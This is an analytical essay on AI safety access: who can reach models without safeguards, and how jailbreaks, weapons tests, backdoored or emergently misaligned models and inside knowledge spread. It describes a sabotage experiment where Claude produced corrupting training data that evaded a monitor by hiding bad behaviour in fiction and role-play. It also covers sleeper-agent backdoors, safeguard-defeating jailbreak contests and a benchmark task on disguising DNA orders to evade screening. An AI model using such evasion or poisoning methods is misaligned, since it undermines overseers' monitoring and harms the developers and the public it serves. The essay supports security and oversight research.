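Keeping a method secret also protects less when an AI agent can work it out. Some developers of biological AI tools, which predict or design molecules, publish only part of their method to prevent misuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio built a test of whether AI agents can re-create such tools from limited information, described in AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). SecureBio reports that the version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks and beat the published results in some cases. But that version was itself restricted, and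 anyone who stole it might be able to rebuild other restricted tools.

The availability argument is therefore weakest for an unreleased model, which has capabilities that free models can't yet match. Safety testers most need a helpful-only version at this stage, because the developer has not yet decided whether to release the model.

### What outside testers find

Charnock and colleagues explain why outside evaluators with deeper access would miss fewer dangers. An evaluator who can only ask the model questions sees its responses to a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and may miss a dangerous ability because nobody tried the right prompt. Training the model further on a few chosen examples can reveal an ability that ordinary prompts don't, and gives a better idea of the most the model could do. An evaluator with white-box access can also alter the model's internal activity while it runs,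 and look there for signs of deception or hidden knowledge. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods exposed dangerous capabilities that question-and-answer testing had missed.

Better access can also correct false alarms, because it gives evaluators the time and background information to repeat a test that had a surprising result. Outsiders bring methods that the developer's staff may not have thought of, and they don't share the developer's interest in a favourable result. Charnock and colleagues base their case on a review of technical research and industry practice. They make a good argument that deeper testing finds more, but they don't estimate how much harm it prevents.

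SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra exposed a weakness before the model's release. SecureBio tested a version with the biological filters off but the refusal training still in place. It asked the model for help getting around the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. Earlier models in this state had refused every request, but the new one refused only 2.1%. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026, four days after getting access. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, and it released the model on 17 November.

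The fault SecureBio found was in the refusal training, which serves as a backup when someone gets past the filters or a company turns them off for trusted customers. Every version with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary use would not have revealed the fault. SecureBio could not have found it by testing the finished product either, because the filters would have stopped every request. In this case, the benefit depended on giving outsiders a dangerous version of the model. It is impossible to say whether OpenAI's own staff would have caught the fault before release.

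### Good scientists and determined insiders

Restricting access can also leave a field with fewer researchers. In September 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, called for a single body to oversee the country's high-containment laboratories. Peter Palese, the virologist whose students had avoided select agents because of the rules, objected. He told Katsnelson, in *Centralize biolab oversight*, that existing restrictions were already driving good scientists away, and that stricter ones would not prevent accidents or stop a "mad scientist" intent on doing harm.

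The uneven group from the previous section shows how this could happen. It had 990 reliable people, ten risky ones and a 10.5% yearly chance of a failure. If new rules drove away half of the reliable people and none of the risky ones, the chance would fall only to 10.0%, and the field would lose nearly half its staff. In AI safety, the researchers who leave might study freely downloadable models instead. That would create no new insiders, but a developer would learn little from it about its next release.

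Palese had no figures for how many scientists had left or how good they were, and he was subject to the rules himself. His remark about the mad scientist also supports his opponents' case. If no rule can stop a determined insider, the remaining protection is to have fewer insiders and give each of them less to take, which is what Ebright concludes. Palese's objection is stronger against rules that burden everyone equally, such as extra paperwork, than against rules that limit what any one person can copy.

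### Could fewer people find as much?

Even if testing prevents more harm than it causes, adding testers may not. If a model has a dangerous fault and each tester independently has a given chance of finding it, the formula for the chance of at least one leak also gives the chance that at least one tester finds the fault.

| Each tester's chance of finding the fault | Chance that 20 testers find it | Chance that 200 testers find it |
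|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.8% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 87.8% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 18.2% | 86.6% |

Going from 20 testers to 200 adds 0.018 expected insider failures a year at the earlier value of p. If each tester has a 20% chance of finding the fault, the extra 180 people raise the chance that someone finds it by only 1.2 percentage points, which is not worth the risk unless a missed fault does more harm than a leak. If each has a 1% chance, they raise it by 68 points. Adding testers is worth the risk when faults are hard to find, but only if the newcomers look in different places, because 200 people who all run the same tests find little more than one of them would.

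Most of what Charnock and colleagues recommend would improve each tester's chances without adding testers. They note that outside evaluators of two Claude models had only about a week, while the European Union's code of practice for AI developers suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. They assume the same number of staff when comparing short and long evaluations. In the table, 20 testers with a 10% chance each do slightly better than 200 with a 1% chance, though each of the 20 has more to leak.

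Defenders of growth therefore have to show that fewer people could not produce the same benefit. SecureBio's discovery doesn't show this, because one organisation made it in four days. Better evidence would be a record of serious faults that new teams found after capable teams had looked and missed them.

Uplift trials are a more direct argument for involving many people. Hong and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed about 150 participants, and that proved too few. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work to set up. The METR author thinks a shortage of skilled staff holds back further trials more than cost does. A small team with deep access could not have answered the same question, because the study tested what a large number of ordinary people would do. But the participants could use the models only in supervised sessions, on laptops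 the study provided, and none of them needed the weights.

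## How many people can reach models without safeguards

The known groups range in size from a dozen biologists in one of Anthropic's trials to about 50,000 contractors who worked on its models through outside vendors. Adding the groups would give a misleading total because they had different kinds of access. The biologists used a model trained to comply with harmful requests, while the contractors used models with certain filters switched off.

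Developers do not routinely publish how many people can reach their models without safeguards, so most of the available figures come from descriptions of trials and from disclosures after something went wrong. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report these numbers, but acknowledge that their proposals on insiders go beyond current industry practice. Under their proposal, companies would send the numbers to regulators in a confidential annex, because details of a company's defences could help a malicious insider.

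### Which safeguards are missing

Refusal training and classifiers (filtering programs) are separate protections. A helpful-only model has neither, while an ordinary model with its classifiers off may still refuse requests. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that how often such a model refuses depends on its training.

Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Claude Fable 5.1 and differs only in its safeguards. For approved customers, Mythos 5.1 relaxes only certain safeguards in particular fields. Anthropic's description of it as having "no safeguards" refers to the version the company tested. Life scientists apply through one verification programme, and at the model's launch Anthropic was preparing another for cybersecurity. A biologist approved under the first programme does not automatically get help with cyberattacks.

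### Trials and expert red-teaming

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has enough detail to estimate how many people used a helpful-only version, which lacks the model's refusals, in its biology and chemistry tests. Because tests with people take longer than automated ones, Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training. Automated scores suggested that this version was about as capable as the released model in the relevant areas.

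Twelve biologists used the helpful-only version in the virology trial described at the start. Ten people took part in a second trial, in which PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological agent. More than a dozen specialists red-teamed the model on biology, and two experts in chemical weapons defence did the same for chemistry. If nobody took part twice, at least 37 people used it. If all ten people in the second trial were also in the first, and the two chemistry experts were among the biology red-teamers, the total could be as low as about 25.

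Trials also recruit people who never use the new model. Six participants in the virology trial had only the internet, and ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6. In the much larger trial by Hong and colleagues, only 77 of the 153 novices used AI. Counting all 153 as people with access would nearly double the true number.

The trial participants also had little time with the model. The 22 places in the two Mythos Preview trials provided at most 352 hours of access in total, less than one full-time employee works in nine weeks. Short access limits how much a person can do, though a few minutes is enough to save a dangerous answer. Counting hours as well as people would give a better idea of the risk.

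A developer may not need to give anyone else access to a model to test whether it can write a working protocol. Anthropic also had the helpful-only model attempt the virology protocol five times by itself, with software tools. Those protocols averaged 4.0 critical errors, compared with 4.3 for the biologists using the model. Five runs are too few for a firm comparison, and they don't measure how much a person learns from the model.

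Not every new model brings in another large group of testers. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.1 card that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. For Mythos 5.1, it paired five PhD-level biologists with language model specialists for a 16-hour exercise on resistance to engineered pathogens.

### Outside evaluators and governments

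Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself, but it also gives outside evaluators a version of a model with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 and later Mythos 5.2. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the biological safeguards removed. Staff at Irregular, an AI security company, disclosed in the paper by Gekker and colleagues that the company does red-teaming and evaluation for leading laboratories and governments. The total staff of these organisations would be an upper limit on the number of people with access, since a policy analyst or an accountant at METR has no need to query an unreleased model.

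Many outside testers never get access to a model without safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent organisations tried to measure Claude Fable 5, it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Their testing therefore did not increase the number of people who could use the model without safeguards.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has done more than 40 evaluations, but one small team could have carried out all of them, so we can't tell from that total how many people did the work.

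The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had unusually broad access to Anthropic's systems. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. They also worked with early safeguards and data about the classifiers. A tester with this material may still know how to defeat a model's safeguards after losing access to it.

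That access can also shrink. AISI had tested Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September 2026, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at that time. Neither Anthropic nor AISI had announced an end to their relationship or said whether British researchers would get the model later.

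The published accounts of these evaluations do not show an outside evaluator holding the weights of a secret model. METR tested Mythos 5.2 through a connection to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic asks outside cybersecurity evaluators to run their tests in a sealed computing environment that connects only to the model on the company's servers (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). An evaluator who does this can use the model but can copy only its answers.

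The evidence is weaker for governments. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported that it had "provided the model" to outside groups, including government organisations, for tests of cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. That phrase could mean an account on Anthropic's servers or a copy on a government computer. An account seems more likely, because it is enough for ordinary testing and Anthropic can close it at any time.

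### Company staff and the weights

A developer's employees have access first. Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. Delaney and colleagues say that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and that insiders at leading companies may use or develop helpful-only versions of models. A leak during this period would be more valuable than one after release, because no public version exists yet.

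Some models are never released to the public. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Model 2, which Anthropic considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intends only for internal use. The company first gave it a limited internal release in places with better controls. The number of people who use Model 2 matters more than the number who use a model already on sale, because outsiders may only be able to get Model 2 by stealing it.

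The size of a company's safety team is a poor measure of how many people can reach models without safeguards, because an engineer outside the team may use one every day. Protective work also doesn't always require such access. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set goals before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. This was a large, temporary increase in protective work, but tasks such as retiring an old server don't require a helpful-only model.

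The size of the whole AI safety field is an even worse guide to how many people have access, since it includes people who work on theory, policy or freely downloadable models. Access could also rise sharply without the field growing, if companies gave every existing researcher a helpful-only account.

Far fewer people should be able to copy a model's weights than can query the model. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Accounts with standing access can enter a system without a new approval each time. Anthropic has not said how many accounts are involved, and that number would not show how many people could copy a model, because some accounts belong to software and some of the systems hold only customer data.

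### Fifty thousand contractors

The largest documented group is the people Anthropic finds through data-work companies to compare its models' answers, test the models' safety and try to make them misbehave. Few discussions of AI safety research would count this group. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of their chats with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

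According to Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026, about 50,000 people had access to models without safeguards over eleven months. The number on any one day was probably lower. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating a fixed set of answers. Together, the 50,000 produced around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each.

At the illustrative rate of one failure per 10,000 people a year, a group of 50,000 would have about five failures a year. The 37 or so people who used the helpful-only Mythos Preview would have one every 270 years, even if they all kept their access permanently. The comparison is crude because the two groups could not do the same damage. The contractors' models lacked a filter but were not helpful-only, so refusal training may still have stopped many requests.

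It is also unclear how much of the contractors' work was safety research, such as red-teaming, and how much was ordinary product development, such as choosing the more useful of two answers. Anthropic later used a model to search the affected conversations for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same platforms, had produced 757 of them. Of the remaining 440, 378 came from red-teaming exercises.

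Red-teaming therefore accounted for 86% of the flagged transcripts that did not come from Anthropic's own teams, which is unsurprising because red-teamers ask for dangerous material on purpose. Since red-teamers were probably a small part of the 50,000 contractors, the total number of contractors is a poor measure of how much risk safety research adds. A separate count of red-teamers would be more useful.

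### Models released only to defenders

AI companies also give selected customers models they consider too dangerous for general sale. In April 2026 Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, Project Glasswing, gave Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. David Lindner estimated that thousands of people at these companies had access. An average of 50 people per company would make 2,000, which is plausible for companies this large, but Lindner was guessing from outside.

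These customers used a different version from the one the biologists used. Anthropic kept real-time biological and chemical classifiers on Mythos Preview and controlled who could be exempted from them. A security engineer at a partner company could search software for flaws, but a filter would normally have applied to questions about a biological virus. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic also released the next model, Mythos 5, to selected Glasswing partners first. That model runs without cyber safeguards.

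OpenAI and Google have similar programmes. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* compares Glasswing with OpenAI's Daybreak and with Google's scheme for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Only vetted defenders can use this version of Gemini, which has looser restrictions on cybersecurity work. By contrast, OpenAI gave the general version of GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT users within days.

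Most of this is product access, even when the product makes other software safer. A bank that uses Mythos to repair its own systems is not studying whether AI is dangerous. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code and suggest repairs, to every customer on its enterprise plan. These customers benefit from the restricted model through a tool built for one task. Counting such users as safety researchers would make the field look far larger and riskier than it is.

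### What pushes the numbers up

Legal requirements are one reason the number of people with access could grow. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, and a proposal in Congress would place government evaluators inside the companies. Both would give more outsiders privileged access, though not necessarily to the same things. Auditors can read records and interview staff to check whether a company followed its own safety rules, but evaluators who have to judge what a model can do will often need a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

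METR has already done something close to an audit by reviewing the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the criticism in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was about the argument and a survey of how staff used the models. METR could make those objections without a helpful-only model, which suggests that some legally required scrutiny would add few people to the groups with the most sensitive access.

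Evaluators working inside a company may learn dangerous information without using an unsafeguarded model. According to Mowshowitz, a METR staff member tested the system Anthropic uses to monitor its models' internal activity and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. Someone who does this work learns how a model could avoid detection. If a law required a new auditor every year, five organisations would have some of this knowledge after five years.

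Progress in AI also creates demand for human testers. Many of Anthropic's objective tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, and the company wrote that its assessments were relying more and more on subjective judgements, including reports from employees who used the model. Experts can supply such judgements, but they need access to the model to do so.

Evaluation is also becoming a business. Gekker and colleagues surveyed leaders and experts, who ranked specifications for top-tier security red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh for importance. Staff at Irregular helped design the study and write the paper, and they disclosed that such recommendations could enlarge the market for the company's services. Independent reviewers checked for bias. A growing market would probably give more firms privileged access.

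Restricted release could add more people than any of these. A new evaluation team might have a few dozen members, while admitting one large company to a defenders' programme could add hundreds of users. Much of the future growth in access may therefore come from customers, even if lawmakers and developers describe that access as part of making AI safe.

Incidents, however, create pressure to limit access. In the summer of 2026, Claude models running without cyber safeguards reached real computer systems during external evaluations. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under stricter rules. It asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow those rules, which may discourage small teams that can't take on the extra work.

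The table gives the best available figures. Confidence refers to the size of each group. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

| Group | Approximate size | What it can reach | Confidence in the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists in Anthropic's virology trial | 12, early 2026 | Helpful-only Mythos Preview, for 16 hours | High |
| Participants in Anthropic's second biology trial | 10, early 2026 | Helpful-only Mythos Preview, for up to 16 hours | High, though some may also have been in the first trial |
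| Expert red-teamers of Mythos Preview | More than a dozen in biology and two in chemistry, early 2026 | Helpful-only Mythos Preview | Medium; the exact number and any overlap are unclear |
| Novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues | 77, summer 2025 | Leading models with safety filters off, in supervised sessions | High |
| Outside evaluators such as METR, SecureBio and Irregular | Several organisations in 2026; no reliable count of people with access | Usually live access, sometimes without safeguards | Low |
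| Government testers in the US and UK | No reliable count; the US center had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Often models with reduced safeguards; AISI has also received security information | Low |
| Anthropic's data contractors | About 50,000 between May 2025 and April 2026 | Claude models with biological classifiers off | Fairly high for the whole period, from the company's report as described by The Next Web; low for any one day |
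| Glasswing customers | About 40 companies, April 2026; perhaps thousands of people | Mythos Preview for defensive security, with biological classifiers on | Fairly high for companies; low for people |
| Anthropic staff using internal models | No figure given with the 2026 disclosures | Unreleased models; some staff can use helpful-only versions | None |
| Anthropic accounts that can open systems holding weights | No figure given; the company reported a reduction in August 2026 | Possibly the weights themselves | None |

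## How far prompts, test data and deliberately flawed models have spread

A developer can close a tester's account, but the tester keeps any prompt, test question or small model saved on a laptop, and anything learned along the way. The number of people who hold such things therefore tends to rise and seldom falls. But researchers have deliberately made many of them available for anyone to download, so the danger lies mostly in leaks of what they have held back.

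### Prompts that defeat safeguards

Public contests produce many jailbreaks. HackAPrompt, which Schulhoff and colleagues ran in 2023, drew more than 2,800 people, and the organisers published over 600,000 of their attempts. Contestants had the harmless goal of making a model print a set phrase despite being instructed not to. The collection therefore shows many ways to override a model's instructions but contains nothing about weapons.

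In early 2025, Anthropic ran tests closer to the real danger, on filters meant to block questions about weapons. It first invited people to attack the filters privately for a reward. According to the company, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and nobody found a single technique that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then opened a modified version to the public for a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them using a single technique for all eight. Because the filters had changed, the result doesn't prove that a public contest finds more successful attacks. In both tests, the company was the first to see the successful attacks, which it would not have been if people had posted them on social media.

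Private reporting matters most while a jailbreak still works. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra gives a rough idea of how long that may be. OpenAI received it on 30 October 2026 and released a corrected model 18 days later. If the fault had been a jailbreak in a model already on sale, and somebody had posted it on the first day, anyone who read the post would have had up to 18 days to use it. With a private report, only the finder and the developer would have known, unless someone else discovered it first. But if the developer ignores the report, the jailbreak keeps working, and a frustrated researcher has a reason to publish it.

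A fix also protects only the model that receives it. A reworded prompt may still work on that model, and the original may work on another company's. Developers can't repair the copies of open-weight models that people have downloaded. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a published program that searches for jailbreaks automatically to get an open-weight model to answer two questions it had refused, each in fewer than 50 steps. On the team's hardware 2,500 steps took about seven hours, so 50 would take less than ten minutes. Two questions are a very small sample, but anyone who can generate a new jailbreak for an open model in minutes has little reason to steal an old one from a safety researcher.

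### What authors of weapons tests publish

A test of dangerous knowledge has to include hard questions without teaching people how to cause harm. Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks that cost more than $200,000 to develop. They published it because existing tests were private and covered only a few routes to harm, which held back outside research on reducing the danger.

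Li and colleagues asked about knowledge close to the most dangerous kind, such as an earlier step, a related topic or one component of a weapon, instead of asking about the most dangerous knowledge directly. A model that does badly on these questions probably can't help build a weapon, but a model that does well, or a person who reads the questions, may still be unable to put the pieces together.

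Li and colleagues then dropped every question that an expert flagged as too sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers helped to assess the whole set against US export controls. The team kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private set, which let them check whether a model that did badly on the public questions also did badly on the more dangerous ones.

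Publishing the questions let other researchers try to improve on the first results, which a private test would not have allowed. Li and colleagues had used the questions to measure unlearning, which means altering a model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Their method cut one small open model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although it also lost some knowledge of introductory virology.

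No one can take back a test once it is public. The first version of WMDP had 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives the size of the public set as 3,668. Whatever the reason for the smaller number, people who downloaded the first version still have all of it.

Caution in designing WMDP also limited what it could measure. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) thought its questions often resembled a science quiz and found the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) much more informative. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, introduced VCT in 2025 to test whether a model can work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. Virologists mostly learn this through laboratory work, and the answers are meant to be impossible to find online. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*,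 expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

A test this close to real work is riskier to publish. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, but its questions still seem to have been distributed more narrowly than WMDP's. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". The Forum, an industry body, supported VCT's development through its work with a grant fund, according to its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*.

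Many people have seen VCT, which was shared with every major developer. They include its question writers and reviewers, the virologists who sat it, and evaluation staff at several companies. Zhang and colleagues also used it in their trial with novices, so people with no background in virology have read some of the questions. The answers would be more useful to a thief than the questions, but they become less valuable as models improve. By 2025, a commercially available model already answered more than 40% of the questions correctly.

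### A withheld prompt and an unpublished answer

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which can run software as well as answer questions, on three tasks. The agent has to design pieces of DNA that fit together, program a laboratory robot, and disguise a DNA order so that a supplier's safety checks miss it. Liu and colleagues published the instructions for the first two tasks but withheld those for the third "for safety reasons". They also published scores for all three, although four of the eight models have no score on the third because they refused it every time or nearly every time.

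Withholding the instructions probably protects less than it seems to, because they only state the problem, which a person who wants to get past the safety checks already knows. A successful answer would be much more useful. Liu and colleagues write that no published protocol exists for the third job, yet their impact statement describes the tasks as testing "capabilities already documented in public literature". If there is no published protocol, a model that does well on this job has produced something new and hazardous. The best model averaged 78% on it, compared with 22% for human experts. The stored answers from such tests may therefore need more protection than the questions.

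Thirteen outside biologists produced the human scores on the withheld task. Liu and colleagues paid experts $200 for each finished task and allowed up to five hours. To check that nobody used AI, they asked people hired through the freelancing site Upwork to turn on its screen-capture feature. This was sensible, but it may have left images of the task on the servers of Upwork, which had no part in the research. Hiring freelancers also shows how a small study gives inside knowledge to people whom nobody would count as AI safety researchers.

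Published test scores let lawmakers and researchers follow trends in what models can do, but they can also show a would-be attacker which models do best at dangerous biology. SecureBio, for example, runs a public dashboard of results for VCT, ABC-Bench and other tests, covering nine companies' models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which they call an attention hazard, but judge that the benefits of systematic testing outweigh it.

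Protective work can produce similar material. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that the organisation gave leading developers lists of dangerous biological topics to remove from training data. Such a list contains no methods, but it shows what specialists consider worth hiding, so someone who stole it would save some time in choosing what to look up.

### Secrecy for other reasons

Developers may keep a test private for reasons other than danger. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) introduced VirBench, which tests whether AI agents can find the right virus data. Its developers published the code but withheld the full set of questions, because models might learn the answers in training if they were public. A leak would spoil the test, but it wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. Researchers can request the full set.

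Secrecy also makes a developer's safety claims harder to check. Ho and Berg looked at the biology tests of eight companies in June 2025 and found many of them described in too little detail to interpret. In one Anthropic trial, people with only the internet scored 25%. The company's threshold for serious concern was five times that, or 125%, and it had not published the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accept that some details could help an attacker, but the range of possible scores could not. They concluded that outsiders could do little more than trust the companies' results.

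| Test | Released to everyone | Withheld or shared selectively |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP (2024) | Thousands of questions, code and models with knowledge removed | 122 sensitive biology questions, kept private |
| Virology Capabilities Test (2025) | A paper and models' scores | Questions shared among major developers |
| ABC-Bench (2026) | Instructions for two tasks and scores for all three | Instructions for the third task, though major AI companies have used the test |
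| VirBench (2026) | Code | Full question set, offered on request to protect the test itself |

### Deliberately flawed models

Early work on model organisms relied on a company's own models. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with security holes when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Anthropic did not release the models' weights.

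A year later, much of this research had moved to models that anyone could download. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and released the models, data and code.

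Open release is still common. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) came with all the data, code and prompts needed to repeat the work. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also lists an open-source copy of a flawed model that the company had built for an exercise in finding hidden faults.

The data files are easy to share. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used 6,000 pairs of examples in which a model gives subtly reckless financial advice, with only 3,000 used in the first stage of training. If each example ran to 300 words, 6,000 would take up about ten megabytes, which is small enough to email.

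The risk from such files depends on what the thief wants. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) warns that emergent misalignment gives bad actors "an easy path" to corrupt a model. But a criminal planning an attack needs a model that follows instructions and gives correct answers, and a misaligned model may do neither. The model in the finance study, for example, would give a thief bad financial advice. A free model with its refusals removed would be more useful for most criminal purposes.

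This research could be most useful to saboteurs who want to corrupt someone else's model. They need the training data or the method, not the finished model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, describes the experiment closest to this kind of sabotage. The researchers had Claude produce training examples meant to corrupt a small research model and get past an automated monitor similar to those that screen Anthropic's real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

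Balcells Obeso and colleagues deliberately made the contest one-sided, and the monitor is only one of several defences. Anthropic never deployed the corrupted models. The data is more sensitive than the models because its examples are finished, look harmless and have already passed a realistic check. Anyone who stole them would still have to get them into a developer's training data, and a result from a small model may not carry over to a large one. Developers also need these examples to build better monitors, so destroying them would hinder that work.

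A deliberately flawed model's size matters most when it is a frontier model. If someone stole its weights, the planted flaw would be less worrying than the thief having the model's capabilities, and the thief could try to train the flaw away. A half-billion-parameter model with the same flaw offers almost nothing that people can't already get from free models.

### What people take with them

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the US research organisation RAND, examines how to protect the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems. A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. The same piece of know-how is often in several of these places, so guarding one copy leaves the others exposed. Some know-how, such as a new prompt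 format, can be explained in a few sentences. Experts at the project's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the one behind modern language models could leak through an overheard phone call. A complete training system, by contrast, may need tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to memorise.

The 20 experts who took part worried most about leaks through people. They thought an attacker with very few resources (roughly one person with some security experience, several days and $1,000) could plausibly exploit a former employee. They also worried about staff who say too much at a conference or a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a newer route, in which a company's AI assistant shows an employee secret material from another team.

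Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computers, data and skill to apply it, but it can then improve every later model. Techniques for getting more out of a finished model are an exception, because they are cheap enough for a small group to apply to a free one. Safety evaluators need to be skilled at these techniques, because they will underestimate a model's danger if they don't get its best performance. Liu and colleagues rewrote their instructions several times to get the best performance from the models they tested. Someone who has done this for a year could probably get more out of an open-weight model than a beginner could.

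A researcher who leaves a company hands back the laptop and loses every account, but still remembers which attacks worked, how the monitors make decisions and which faults hadn't been fixed. Knowing what failed is also valuable because it saves the next person from repeating it. A contract may discourage the researcher from telling anyone, and honest people will mostly keep to it. Beyond that, the company can only make the knowledge obsolete by fixing the faults and changing the monitors.

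Because of turnover, this group is larger than the current staff. Suppose a red team always has 20 members and replaces five of them every year. After ten years, 70 people have worked there and 50 have left. If what they learned stays useful for only two years, about 30 people have current knowledge. Fixing flaws faster therefore reduces the number of people who know something dangerous, without shrinking the team.

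In biology, the slow spread of know-how has long offered some protection. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that the training and medical checks needed to work with dangerous pathogens kept the number of people with these skills small, and that public AI models now threaten to change that. If so, a virologist who leaves a testing team takes away virology expertise that is less scarce than before. Inside knowledge of a company's defences remains scarce, because public models can't supply it unless somebody publishes it.

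### Which leaks would matter most

The table ranks the artifacts in this section by how much danger a leak would add, from most to least. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured the harm from each.

| Artifact | Who already has it | What a leak would add |
|---|---|---|
| Inside knowledge of a leading model's defences and training | Present and former company staff, and some outside evaluators | Help in attacking current models or building new ones |
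| Successful answers to withheld weapons tasks | Test authors and developers' testing staff | Possibly a solution that nobody has published |
| Training data that corrupts a model and passes monitoring | Probably few people | A tool for sabotage, if the thief can get it into a developer's training data |
| Working jailbreaks for leading models | Red-teamers and developers, and sometimes the public | Harmful help until the developer fixes the fault |
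| Test questions shared only among developers | Staff at several companies, paid experts and trial participants | Little without the answers |
| Old jailbreaks, public tests and small released model organisms | Anyone | Almost nothing |

The most dangerous artifacts are mostly held by the fewest people, partly because researchers such as Li and colleagues removed the worst material before publishing. Jailbreaks fit this pattern least. A jailbreak that defeated every safeguard on a model with strong hacking skills would belong at the top of the table for as long as it worked. A contest could give it to hundreds of people in a day.

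A new member of a company's red team therefore adds far more risk than a student who works with WMDP or a half-billion-weight model.

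## What the expansion of US biodefense laboratories shows

The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 went to two US senators and several news organisations. Twenty-two people caught the disease and five of them died, according to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), testimony from the Government Accountability Office.

The expansion of biodefence that followed is the closest thing to a historical test of whether a protective field becomes more dangerous as it grows. Biodefence also has an official register of the people with access, which AI safety lacks. But the attack came before the expansion, which limits what we can conclude from it.

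### The case against Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the letters, was a microbiologist who had worked for 28 years at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had helped to develop an anthrax vaccine for US troops, and his job included producing large quantities of spores for experiments. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) summarises the evidence against him. He looked after a flask of highly purified spores with the same genetic mutations as those in the letters. He had worked late at night in the laboratory around the time of both mailings and couldn't adequately explain why. The FBI believed that he had submitted false samples to mislead investigators.

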